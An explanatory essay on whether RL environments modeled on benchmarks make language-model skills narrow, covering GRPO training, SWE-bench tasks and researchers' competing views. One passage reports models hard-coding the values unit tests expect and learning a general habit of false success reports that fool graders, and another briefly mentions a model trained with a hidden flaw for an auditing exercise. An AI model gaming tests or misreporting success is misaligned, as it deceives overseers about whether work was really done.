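# Do training environments modeled on benchmarks make AI skills narrow?

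## How language models are trained and tested on graded tasks

Developers build large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots and coding assistants, in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict text. In a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes higher-scoring behavior more likely. Developers and customers then compare the finished models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule.

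Many RL tasks look a lot like the tasks in public benchmarks. Critics think this explains why models with very high scores still have trouble with ordinary work. Other researchers think practice on enough different tasks builds general skill, even if many of those tasks look like test questions. A third view attributes the gap to the benchmarks, which measure only part of what real work requires. Much of the dispute depends on how the training works.

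### What an RL environment contains

An RL environment is a setting in which a model attempts tasks using the tools it is given and receives a score for each attempt. In January 2026, the research group Epoch AI published interviews by Barber and Denain with 18 people from environment startups and AI laboratories. One example Barber and Denain give is a copy of the Airbnb website, where the model has to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a given city on certain dates. The model receives a structured description of the page and responds with clicks and typed text, and a program checks the final answer. Another example is a copy of Excel, which can support hundreds of tasks, such as building a pivot table from raw data. Most mathematics problems barely need an environment, since the model only has to think and answer.

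*Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a technical overview, breaks every environment into five parts: a task description, a starting state that the model's actions can change (such as files or a database), a set of tools, a verifier and a harness.

The verifier, or grader, is the program, rubric or judge that scores an attempt. Code is the cheapest and most repeatable verifier, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) warns that it can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A second language model with a rubric handles open-ended work better, but its scores vary from run to run and someone has to calibrate them against human judgment. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks whose results a program can check. Researchers applied it first to mathematics and coding because answers in those fields are easy to check.

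The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools and prompts, and it runs a control loop that shows the model what has happened so far, carries out the action the model chooses, and returns the result. A score measures the model and harness together, and changing the harness alone can change the score greatly. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 2.7% of one set of programming tasks with an early harness and 28.3% with a better one.

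### A software task from start to finish

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known format for software tasks in *SWE-bench*. They collected about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. They kept the 2,294 that resolved a reported issue and included tests that showed the fix worked.

One of these tasks concerns SymPy, a Python library for algebra. The starting state is a commit, or saved snapshot, of SymPy's code from before its developers fixed a particular bug. The change request is the text of the original bug report, which describes an error about a variable with no value that a user got after calling the function kernS on the expression "(2*x)/(x-1)". The model has to find the cause in the code and edit the files to fix it.

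The verifier then runs two groups of tests. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and must pass on the edited code. For the SymPy bug, the test calls kernS on the expression from the bug report and checks that it returns the correct expression. The pass-to-pass tests check that whatever worked before the edit still works. The task counts as solved only if both groups pass. The model never sees the fail-to-pass tests, so it cannot simply write code to fit them.

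The average task described by Jimenez and colleagues has a 195-word report and a codebase of 438,000 lines, of which the developers' own fix touches about 33. Finding the right lines is therefore a large part of the work. About nine fail-to-pass tests check the fix, and a median of 51 further tests check other functionality. The grade reflects only what these tests check. A researcher told Barber and Denain that some passing solutions make better engineering trade-offs than others, but ordinary unit tests give them all the same grade.

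Graders can give partial credit, as Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) did when they trained a model on 1,000 tasks in this format for *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*. An attempt that satisfied 3 of 12 requested checks earned 0.25, but one that satisfied all 12 and broke one existing test earned nothing.

### One training step

The common training method compares several attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and used 64 attempts per question. Later work on software often uses eight.

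Suppose the model tries the SymPy task eight times. Its output is partly random, so the attempts differ. The verifier gives each attempt a score r, here 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training program then works out an "advantage" for each attempt i:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If two of the eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that the words and actions in the successful attempts become more probable and those in the failures less so. In the basic method, the same advantage applies to every step of an attempt, so a mistaken step in an attempt that ends in a correct fix also becomes more probable, and it takes many attempts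 to cancel out this effect.

Researchers use "base model" to mean whatever model this training starts from. Mehta and colleagues, for example, started from Kimi K2.7 Code, a released coding model that had already gone through earlier rounds of training.

Under this formula, the model learns nothing from a task if all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, because every score then equals the mean and every advantage is zero. When each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of this is p^8 + (1 − p)^8. For a task with a 10% success rate, that is about 43%, nearly all of it from groups in which every attempt fails. The chance is 66% at a 5% success rate and less than 1% at a 50% success rate.

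Groups with mixed results also differ in how hard they push on the model. Let p now stand for the share of a group's G attempts that succeeded. There are pG successes, each with an advantage of (1 − p)/√(p(1 − p)), and (1 − p)G failures, each with an advantage of the size p/√(p(1 − p)). Adding up the sizes gives 2G√(p(1 − p)), a result that *Harder Is Better* (2026) states as a theorem. It is largest when exactly half the attempts succeed. For eight attempts the numbers are:

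| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure | Total size of the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 5.3 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 6.9 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 8.0 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 0 | none | 0 |

The second column explains the remark in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that dividing by the standard deviation favors questions that the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. A lone success in a hard group gets a very large advantage, although the group's total is still smaller than that of an evenly split group.

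The peak at one half does not depend on that division. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Pass-Rate Control*, checked four measures of how much a model can learn from a group's scores, including one that leaves the division out, and all four peak at one half. The simplest is the number of success-failure pairs, which is 16 when four of eight attempts succeed and 7 when one does. To bring groups closer to an even split, they started new attempts partway along a successful one when most attempts at a task failed, and partway along a failed one when most succeeded. A model with 14 billion parameters then reached the ordinary method's best score after 170 training steps instead of 300. The more even split probably explains much of the speedup, although the restarts also gave the model practice from positions it might rarely have reached on its own.

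Developers should not necessarily aim for a 50% success rate throughout training. In experiments with three random seeds, *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) found that moving on to moderately harder tasks beat staying with medium ones, but moving on to even harder ones made results worse. As a rule of thumb, several people Barber and Denain interviewed wanted at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts, partly as proof that the task was possible. One suggested dropping a task once the model solved it about 70% of the time.

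As a model improves, it begins to solve every time the tasks that were once useful for training it, so the developer needs new tasks near the limit of what the model can do. Hand-built benchmarks cannot supply enough of them. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* points out that a benchmark for agents typically has a few dozen to a few hundred tasks, which is enough to measure a model but far too few to train one.

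### One package for training and testing

Benchmarks and RL environments both have tasks, starting states, tools and a verifier, which a harness connects to the model. During training, people use the resulting score to update the model's weights, whereas during testing they keep the weights fixed and just report the score.

Some software lets developers use the same environment for testing and training. Prime Intellect's *verifiers v1*, a toolkit released in July 2026, splits an environment into a set of tasks, a harness and the machine on which the attempt runs. Its documentation includes a toy set of 100 addition questions, scored by exact match, which a user can run as a test or as training material with the same configuration.

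Prime Intellect's *Scaling Agentic RL*, from the same month, applies the toolkit to 23 existing collections with about 365,000 tasks in total. A typical software task in this system has fields for the starting commit, the hidden tests and the reference fix. To check that a task works, the company confirms that the tests pass with the reference fix and fail with no edits. The collections include Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, and roughly 28,000 training tasks with the same format and scoring.

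The format doesn't prevent developers from training on the test, so they have to keep test tasks out of the training data themselves. When Jimenez and colleagues released the benchmark, they also released 19,000 training examples from 37 code repositories that the benchmark doesn't use. Keeping a public test out of the training data over several years is harder. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives contamination, meaning exposure to the test during training, as a reason for dropping a popular 500-task version of the benchmark. Even a developer who avoids contamination completely can still train on thousands of tasks that closely resemble the test.

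### Who chooses the tasks

Pretraining leaves much less room for this kind of resemblance. The researcher John Schulman described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as training a model to imitate everything on the web by predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview that Patel published as *Ilya Sutskever* that nobody had to think hard about which pretraining data to use, because the answer was "everything." He said that RL does require such thought, that all the companies have teams producing new environments for the training mix, and that the range of environments they could produce is huge.

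Developers must therefore decide how many bug reports and how many spreadsheets to include in the training mix, how long the tasks should run, and what counts as success. Public benchmarks are a convenient template because they have a clear format, a working verifier and a score that customers will look at. How often developers copy them is only partly public.

Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of repository tasks and its SWE-bench score goes up. The model may have become a better programmer. It may have picked up habits that suit this one format, such as looking for a small repair and treating the example in the bug report as what the tests will check. Or it may have become better at using one harness. All three would raise the score, and the training would probably produce some of each. Yet as Mehta and colleagues observe, the usual evidence that training worked is a higher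 score on a benchmark whose format the training data shares.

*DeepSeekMath* is an early and fairly mild example. Its RL stage used questions from the training portions of two mathematics datasets, GSM8K and MATH, and the resulting model scored 88.2% and 51.7% on the corresponding tests. The researchers labeled those two tests "in-domain" and treated their other benchmarks as outside the training domain. Scores rose on the other benchmarks too, which suggests that the model had learned more than the quirks of two datasets. But those benchmarks also consisted of mathematics questions with short, checkable answers, so it is unclear whether the gains would carry over to mathematicians' everyday work. The same doubt applies to a coding model whose training tasks and tests share a format.

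## The case that training on test-like tasks makes models narrow

In the November 2025 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said he found it very confusing that models did well on evaluations that looked hard while their economic impact lagged far behind. He gave the example of a user who asks a model to fix a bug. The model agrees but introduces a second bug. When the user points this out, the model apologizes and brings back the first, and the two bugs can keep alternating. It is odd for a model with excellent programming scores to get stuck like this.

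Sutskever had two explanations. The one he spent more time on goes roughly as follows:

1. In reinforcement learning, unlike pretraining, people have to choose what the model practices.
2. When they choose, they take inspiration from the evaluations on which they want the model to look good at release, often without meaning to.
3. Models generalize poorly, so practice on one kind of task does little for other kinds.
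4. Therefore, scores run ahead of usefulness.

Hardly anyone disputes that developers choose their RL tasks. The conclusion also depends on two controversial claims, that these tasks copy evaluations and that training on them generalizes poorly.

Suppose developers copy benchmarks but models generalize well. A model that practiced thousands of small repairs in the style of SWE-bench would also get better at designing software and at not bringing back old bugs. Teaching to the test, meaning training on tasks that resemble a benchmark without using its actual items, would be harmless. Suppose instead that models generalize poorly but developers ignore benchmarks and draw their tasks from what customers ask for. The model would be good at whatever it had practiced, and there would be no particular reason to expect its benchmark scores to overstate its usefulness. They might even understate it.

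Suppose RL raises success on the practiced tasks by 30 points, and 90% of that gain carries over to the benchmark but only 30% carries over to ordinary work. The benchmark score then rises by 27 points while ordinary work improves by 9, so the benchmark overstates the improvement in ordinary work by 18 points. Copying benchmarks raises the first percentage, and poor generalization keeps the second low. If the two percentages were equal, there would be no gap, however low both were.

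Patel joked that the human researchers were the real reward hackers. Reward hacking usually means that a model scores well without doing what its trainers wanted. Patel also saw two possible remedies. Developers could address the copying by adding environments for the missing skills, such as judgment about how to improve a codebase. Or they could address the poor generalization by looking for a training method that lets a model learn from one environment and get better at something else. Sutskever clearly cared more about generalization, which he said was dramatically worse in models than in people.

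He offered little evidence for either claim. His account of companies' environment teams was secondhand, and he was cautious about the rest. He thought that copying happens and that, together with weak generalization, it could explain a lot.

### The two students

Sutskever illustrated weak generalization by comparing two students of competitive programming, in which contestants write short programs to solve set problems. One student practices for 10,000 hours, solves all the problems, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practices for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Sutskever asked which would have the better career, and Patel picked the one who practiced less. Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competitive programming problem ever written and then generate variations.

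The analogy is good for interpreting scores, because a high score after 100 hours of practice is better evidence of general ability than the same score after 10,000. But it doesn't show that the practice made anyone narrow, because the students differ in talent as well as in training. Sutskever said that the one with 100 hours has "the 'it' factor." The other student might have had an even worse career without the practice. Finding out would require comparing the same student with and without the extra 9,900 hours. That is impossible with a person, but a developer can make the comparison with a model by keeping a copy from before the training.

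Patel raised a different objection, that pretraining might itself amount to 10,000 hours of practice because the material is already somewhere in the data. In that case, RL would not be especially to blame. Sutskever answered that pretraining data has two advantages, that it is vast and that nobody has to select it, but conceded that it is very difficult to work out how a model relies on it.

"Narrow" can mean that training leaves a model's other abilities unchanged, or that it damages them. Sutskever's main argument requires only the first meaning. His other explanation, which he called the more whimsical one, involves damage. He suggested that RL may make models a little too single-minded and unaware, even as it makes them more aware in some ways, so that they fail at basic things. If so, choosing better tasks might not help much, since a model could also become single-minded by practicing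 customers' real work.

John Schulman said on a panel hosted by Patel in September 2026 that RL-trained models keep reusing the same story themes and character names, according to Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远* ("How far are we from RSI?"), a Chinese-language account of the discussion. This supports the idea a little, but repetitive fiction is a very different problem from reintroducing a bug.

### Why a benchmark makes an easy training target

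Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, gave a reason to expect the copying that Sutskever attributed to people at AI companies. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), Karpathy reported a general loss of trust in benchmarks. He attributed this to benchmarks being verifiable environments almost by construction. Each comes with a way to score attempts, so developers can immediately apply RLVR to similar tasks.

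A month earlier, in a post that Simon Willison (2025) quoted, Karpathy had listed three conditions a task must meet for a model to practice it. The model must be able to start a new attempt and make many attempts, and there must be a way to reward them. Most mathematics and coding benchmarks easily meet all three.

Karpathy also mentioned synthetic data generation as a weaker form of the same process. For example, a developer might have one model write thousands of problems and worked solutions in the style of a test, discard the solutions with wrong answers, and train another model to imitate the rest. With either method, the developer can train a model on tasks similar to a benchmark's without using its questions. Karpathy thought that teams at AI labs "inevitably" end up building environments that resemble the benchmarks, a practice known as "benchmaxxing."

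If training on test-like tasks makes models narrow, we would expect their abilities to be jagged, meaning very strong on some tasks and weak on others that people find no harder. Karpathy described current models as a genius polymath and a confused grade schooler at the same time, though he granted that human intelligence is also jagged in its own way.

"Inevitably" is too strong a word for what the argument establishes. Benchmarks are easy to train for and developers want good scores, so some of them probably do train for them, but we can't infer from this how much of the training mix consists of test-like environments. In his review, Karpathy also credits RLVR with something that doesn't sound narrow. Models trained on mathematics and code puzzles learned to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth until they had figured things out, and those habits ought to be useful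 well beyond puzzles.

By April 2026 Karpathy was emphasizing a somewhat different cause. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's best coding model could work for an hour and coherently restructure an entire codebase. The example of the loop with the two bugs now looks rather dated. He gave two reasons for this progress. Unit tests give a clear yes or no, whereas writing is much harder to judge, and business customers value coding work, so the biggest part of the team concentrates on it. Neither reason involves benchmarks, so a model could be jagged simply because its developers train it on tasks that are easy to check and that customers pay for.

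### Practicing the test and practicing the job

In *AI in 2025*, an editorial for an annual review of AI safety research, Gavin Leech divided the year's apparent progress into four parts: real gains in general capability, contamination, benchmaxxing, and what he called "usemaxxing." He guessed, with low confidence, that each accounted for a quarter.

Leech defines benchmaxxing as getting a small set of fixed examples right instead of generalizing. Usemaxxing means using RL to master a small set of narrow tasks instead of generalizing more deeply. For example, a benchmaxxed model handles the kinds of workbook and question that appear in a well-known spreadsheet test but struggles when a customer's file has a different layout. A usemaxxed model can build a pivot table in nearly any Excel file, which some people will pay for, but it may struggle in an unfamiliar accounting program.

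If the four parts work as Leech defines them, they should differ in how far each one helps beyond the original test:

| Source of apparent progress | New questions on the same skill | Unfamiliar kinds of work |
|---|---|---|
| General gains | Helps | Helps |
| Contamination | Little or no help | Little or no help |
| Benchmaxxing | Little help | Little help |
| Usemaxxing | Helps | Little help |

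The usemaxxed quarter is real progress for anyone with the right task, so the split does not mean that three quarters of the progress was fake. Contamination can happen without any RL, so only the benchmaxxed and usemaxxed quarters are relevant to whether training tasks make skills narrow. Of those two, only benchmaxxing involves imitating a test.

Leech didn't measure any of these shares either. He called the mixture unknown, and someone with no information about the proportions would also guess an even split. He argued more broadly that models improved in 2025 on things developers had explicitly optimized, such as coding, vision and benchmarks, but did not improve hugely on everything else. He thought this fit a picture in which the training data covers more and more tasks but skill doesn't extend very far beyond them. However, on the three broad measures of ability he distrusted least,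 he found that progress in 2025 was at least as fast as in the earlier years of language models. He wasn't convinced by this evidence, partly because developers are under such pressure to raise every measure.

### Teaching skills one at a time

Patel's own argument, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), concerns usemaxxing more than benchmaxxing. Companies were building environments to teach models to navigate a web browser or write financial models in Excel. Patel argued that if models will soon learn on the job as people do, without needing to rehearse every program they might use, there is no point in training these skills in advance. If they won't, then artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Patel defined as something like the ability to automate 95% of knowledge work, is not close.

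Patel illustrated this with a dinner conversation. A biologist said that part of her recent work was to look at slides and decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or just looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that." Patel thought this missed the point, because another lab prepares its slides differently and the next small task in the same lab is different too. Human workers are valuable, in Patel's view, because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each lab's slides or each new task.

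The essay also quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compared the billions of dollars spent on questions and answers from experts to earlier expert systems, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software by hand. Millidge reasoned that if models need that much tailored material, they still lack the core of learning that an AGI would have.

One reply is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model relearn it for each customer. Patel accepted this for common tools such as browsers and terminals but thought most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to one company.

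Another weakness of the dilemma is that it treats what companies buy as a sign of what they believe about learning, when they may just want revenue. A company that expected human-like learners in three years could still make money from Excel skills in the meantime. In November 2026, *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, by the pseudonymous invertedpassion (2026), described labs still buying task-specific environments by the thousands, and gave cross-border leveraged buyouts as an example of how specialized they can be. These purchases fit Patel's view that skills don't spread by themselves, but they also fit companies simply wanting revenue sooner.

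Patel had better evidence by June 2026. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) examines why models had improved much more slowly at computer use (operating ordinary websites and applications) than at coding and mathematics. Success at computer use is easy to check, since an item was either ordered or not. Patel argued that a task must also be "grindable," meaning that many agents can practice it in parallel. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a code repository, but can't have them all practice the same checkout on Amazon's website, because Amazon would detect and block them. Developers can build imitation websites instead, but this takes a lot of labor.

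Transfer means improvement on tasks that differ from the ones in training. If coding skill transferred freely, models should not have needed so much separate practice at computer use. But Patel acknowledged other likely reasons for this, including a shortage of good image and video data in pretraining, so the comparison is weak evidence. The same essay calls it "an open empirical question" whether RLVR will generalize as well as the labs hope.

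### What changed Patel's mind

In December 2025 Patel expected AGI in the next decade or two. He also dismissed a popular way around the dilemma: training an AI researcher with the current clumsy methods, then having a million copies of it work out how to build a better learner. He compared this to a merchant who loses money on every sale and hopes to make it up in volume. He doubted that a system without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people had failed to solve for decades.

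Eleven months later, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel more or less accepted this route. He now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. A major reason was AI's rapid progress in mathematics, including the solution of a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks AI research resembles the parts of mathematics where AI is strongest. Labs mostly want to know whether a new recipe trains models more efficiently or makes them smarter, and they can test that without a deep new theory. He also cites METR, an independent evaluation organization, which found that Anthropic's progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year before and attributed most of the speedup to AI.

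In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), recorded later that month, Patel still called GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. However, he no longer concluded that AGI is far away because models are narrow. If AI research is one of the things a narrow model can do extremely well, then narrow models can help build general ones.

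Patel's example of reasoning models is compatible with the narrowness view. Researchers developed these models on high-school mathematics and simple coding problems, and the models are now useful in many domains. But his point is about learning methods, which researchers can apply in each new domain with new training tasks, so every resulting skill could still be close to what the model practiced. Patel also said that GPT-6 does basically everything far better than GPT-3, but the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate what RL contributed.

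### What would count against each version

The narrowness view risks explaining every result. Developers keep much of their training data secret, so when a model does something well, a critic can always suppose it was trained for that. The view is worth testing only if its proponents specify in advance where models will do badly.

Sutskever's main argument implies that scores should fall on a held-out test, one with items and ideally a format that the developer could not have trained on, and that they should fall most for the models with the most practice in the old format. The argument would fail if training in one format produced equally large gains on very different tasks, which would refute his claim about generalization, or if the training mix turned out to look no more like the benchmarks than like ordinary work, which would refute his claim about copying.

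If the single-mindedness explanation is right, a model should be worse at some basic abilities after RL than it was before, even when the training tasks are varied and realistic. Leech's essay contains slight evidence of this. OpenAI's o3 did worse than its predecessor on 11% of measured abilities, but the figure for o1, an earlier reasoning model, was zero.

Testing Karpathy's version requires separating the effect of benchmarks from the effect of verifiability. One could compare two skills that are equally easy to check and equally valuable to customers, only one of which has a famous benchmark. If developers build their environments around benchmarks, the skill with the benchmark should improve faster. If both improve at the same rate, ease of checking may still explain why models are jagged, but benchmarks would explain little of it.

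If we take Leech's guess more literally than he probably intended, about half of the apparent gains of 2025 should disappear on fresh questions about the same skills, because contamination and benchmaxxing don't help there. About three quarters should disappear on unfamiliar kinds of work. If only a tenth disappeared on fresh questions, contamination and benchmaxxing together would account for far less of the gains than Leech supposed.

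Patel's December argument would be much weaker if a model with no special training could learn to recognize macrophages from a few corrections by the biologist, and then do the same with the next lab's slides. His newer position could also prove wrong, if AI does most AI research extremely well but the models it produces still can't edit his videos.

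## The case that enough varied environments produce general skill

Language models used to be narrow too. Before 2020, the best results on a language task usually came from a model pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned, or trained further, on that task. OpenAI's GPT-3 often beat these fine-tuned models with just a few examples in its prompt. Many researchers at AI companies expect a similar shift in RL. They agree with critics that training on a few kinds of task makes a model narrow, but they think training on thousands of kinds won't.

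Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) make this case most directly in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*. They expect models trained across thousands of diverse environments to adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. They run Mechanize, a company that builds RL environments, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They criticize existing RL about as harshly as Sutskever does, writing that performance "rapidly deteriorates outside the precise contexts seen during training." But they also note that developers had used little training material. The Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 trained on roughly 600,000 math problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes each, while writing GPT-3's training text would have taken tens of thousands of years.

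### The lesson from pretraining

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw the earlier change firsthand. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from February 2026, he told Patel that GPT-1 had, as he remembered it, learned from fan fiction, and that getting better at predicting such a corpus didn't help much with other text. Generalization came with GPT-2, which learned from a broad collection of web pages. Given a list of house sizes and prices, GPT-2 would continue the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression, although it had never seen that exact problem. Amodei thinks RL is following the same path, from math contests to code and now to many other tasks.

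Amodei's argument responds directly to Patel's question of why companies teach models to use Excel if models will soon learn on the job. Amodei said that at Anthropic "the goal is not to teach the model every possible skill." On this account, an Excel environment belongs in the training mix for the same reason that a page about gardening belongs in the pretraining data, and neither has to be important in itself. If Amodei is right, the purchase of thousands of specialized environments doesn't show that skills fail to spread.

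Sholto Douglas, who works on scaling up RL at Anthropic, had made the same comparison in May 2025 in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, an interview with Patel. He said that fine-tuning made GPT-2-sized models dramatically better at particular things, but that by GPT-4, one broadly trained model generalized better than smaller specialized models. He saw "pretty much the same story playing out" in RL.

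Variety can't fully explain the improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-4, because the models also got much larger and developers used far more computing power. Douglas himself named computing power as part of the explanation. He also mentioned a finding that smaller models keep separate neurons for different languages, while larger ones share more of their representations across languages. A large model might similarly use a single representation of "this step failed" in both Python and Excel, in which case practice in one would help with the other.

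Variety in pretraining data also took almost no effort to get, because people had already written about nearly everything. RL environments cover only what someone has managed to simulate and grade. A thousand of them could differ in subject and still all have a clear goal, a quick result and a way to start over. A model could then generalize very well across them and still do badly at work that has none of these features.

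### Why variety might favor general habits

The proposed mechanism is that adding task formats reduces the average reward from tricks that work in only one format, but not from skills that work in all of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can learn a trick that raises its success rate by 40 points in one format and does nothing in any other, or learn to check its work, which raises success by 2 points in every format. If all the training tasks share the one format, the trick adds 20 times as much reward as checking. With 20 equally common formats, each adds 2 points to the average success rate. With 1,000, the trick adds only 0.04 points, while checking still adds 2.

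The habits Karpathy noticed, breaking problems into steps and backtracking after a mistake, are plausible examples. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, had pointed to the same two in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, published in April 2025. Barnett and colleagues would add following long instructions exactly and not settling for something that merely looks "good enough."

The most ambitious form of the argument also covers learning on the job. Patel described this version in June 2026 for the Dwarkesh Podcast before questioning it. New employees may take six months to become useful. If a model gets good enough at learning within a session, and the session can hold six months of experience, perhaps nobody needs to update its weights for each employer.

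But a large model can still learn tricks from varied training, because it can recognize a format and use the matching trick only there. In group-based training, a trick still gets full credit whenever its format comes up, though that happens less often. With enough training, the model in the example could learn the checking habit and also a separate trick for each of the 1,000 formats. It would then gain 42 points on every familiar format and 2 on an unfamiliar one. So the mechanism is a good reason to expect some general skill from varied training, but not necessarily enough to make the model general.

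The argument also depends on good grading, because training in varied environments reinforces any behavior that earns reward across them, including cheating. Douglas told Patel that models sometimes find out what a unit test expects and write that value directly into the code. When Patel asked how faking tests could lead to anything worse, Douglas said that models generalize the lesson "get the reward." If false reports of success fool the graders in most environments, a model can learn a general habit of making them, the same way it learns to check its work.

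Barnett and colleagues propose handling grading with "replication training." The model receives a detailed specification of an existing program, such as an encryption tool, and has to write one that behaves identically. The original program supplies the right answers, and the internet has plenty of software to copy. They admit that thorough tests are still hard to write and that engineers rarely need an exact copy of a program.

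I'd expect this to help more with grading than with variety.

A hashing tool, a website and a game are very different programs, but someone has already decided exactly what each one should do. Barnett and colleagues themselves doubt that such training would make models good at high-level management or at planning outside software.

### What the laboratories had seen

The best example in the May 2025 interview came from Anthropic's own research. One team trained a model to have a hidden flaw and challenged other teams to find it within three days. A team that studies models' internal workings found it in 90 minutes. Trenton Bricken, one of Douglas's colleagues, then gave a version of Claude the same tools, and it found the flaw too. Douglas pointed out that nobody had used RL to train Claude for this job, and described the job as a mixture of science, coding and understanding language, all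 of which Claude had practiced or read about. This shows that a model can combine familiar skills in a new task, but it is weaker evidence about tasks that need an unfamiliar skill. Bricken said of backtracking that "right now, it's not generalizing incredibly well."

Patel also asked whether there was public evidence that RL on math and code helps in other domains. Douglas cited an OpenAI paper in which models graded answers to medical questions against doctors' criteria. Toner distinguishes how many domains developers can grade automatically from how much training in those domains improves performance in others. The medical paper concerns the first, while Patel asked about the second. A developer who can grade medical answers can train on them directly, without any spillover from math.

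In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that Anthropic already saw "substantial generalization" from tasks it could verify to tasks it couldn't. He is in a good position to know, but outsiders can't check his claim without knowing what Anthropic trained on. He was slightly less sure about work such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars, where generalization might be only partial.

### Would better environments bring a sudden jump?

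In 2025 some people argued that companies had scaled up RL with poor environments, and that AI would leap ahead once they trained on good ones. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, disagreed in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). He thought that environments had been improving steadily and that this already explained a substantial part of recent progress. He expected further improvements to sustain the trend rather than cause a leap, because without steady advances of this kind the trend would have slowed.

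One counterargument was that companies had only just begun to take the quality of environments seriously. Greenblatt replied that the extra effort would be diverted from other projects nearly as useful, so the net gain would be modest. A second was that AIs would soon build good environments themselves. He expected them to help people build mediocre ones well before that, which would spread the benefit over time. A third was that companies had been botching their training runs. He thought fixing this might be equivalent to at most a fourfold increase in effective computing power, or about half a year of progress.

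In the comments on Greenblatt's post, Vladimir Nesov argued that companies need about two years to turn a promising idea into a first-rate model, so RLVR done well would arrive in 2026 or 2027. Another commenter distrusted the comparison with an efficient market because AI companies are short of people and can't test every idea. This objection is fair, since even if past improvements fit the trend, the next one may not.

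Srivatsan Sampath suggested that AI progress on a task depends on whether the task is bounded and whether the AI company has experts in it. Competitive programming is bounded and AI companies are full of programmers, so AI models became good at it early. Financial analysis in Excel is open-ended, and OpenAI was still hiring finance professionals to help build tests for it. On this view, AI improves one domain at a time. Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at the company Baseten, described something similar on the September 2026 panel. According to Zhang, he said that success on a single task can jump from 0.5% to 90%, while the average over dozens of tasks rises smoothly.

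Greenblatt's argument is about speed and is compatible with either view of generalization. He expected better environments to matter a lot, and also expected abilities that are easy to benchmark to improve faster than real-world usefulness.

### Covering nearly everything instead

Some of what the laboratory researchers said supports a weaker position. Patel asked whether a model would be able to do his taxes by the end of 2026, including searching his inbox for receipts. Douglas said it would if someone at a lab cared enough to do some RL on interpreting the tax code. Patel, a little surprised, asked whether models would still be unable to do things nobody had explicitly trained them to do. Later, Bricken said white-collar work would be automated within five years "even if you need to hand spoon every single task to the model." Douglas agreed, though he didn't expect algorithmic progress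 to stall.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (November 2025), Greg Burnham quoted the writer Steve Newman, who asked how far developers can get by "simply putting an insane number of things in distribution," meaning by training on so much that few tasks remain unfamiliar. Burnham contrasted a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability improves performance on everything, with a "contingent" world, in which developers work on each ability separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both. He saw no limit in principle to the second approach, but developers would have to pay for each improvement, and progress would continue only as long as they kept investing.

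Proponents of this view agree with critics that models generalize poorly, but they reject the conclusion that high scores must therefore greatly overstate usefulness. In the earlier example, RL added 30 points on practiced tasks, 27 on the benchmark and 9 on ordinary work. If developers add environments until 80% of ordinary tasks are of a kind the model has practiced, those tasks gain the full 30 points and the others still gain 9, for an average gain of 25.8. The gap between the gains on the benchmark and on ordinary work shrinks from 18 points to 1.2, although the model generalizes no better than before.

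Even when the average share of familiar tasks is high, however, many jobs can include an unfamiliar one, because jobs consist of many tasks. If 95% of tasks are familiar and a job involves 20 different ones, the chance that all 20 are familiar is only about 36%, assuming the unfamiliar tasks are scattered at random. Patel's biologist, whose slides vary from lab to lab, might meet an unfamiliar task every day. Bricken replied to this kind of worry that people need training too, since someone opening Photoshop for the first time would probably look for a demonstration.

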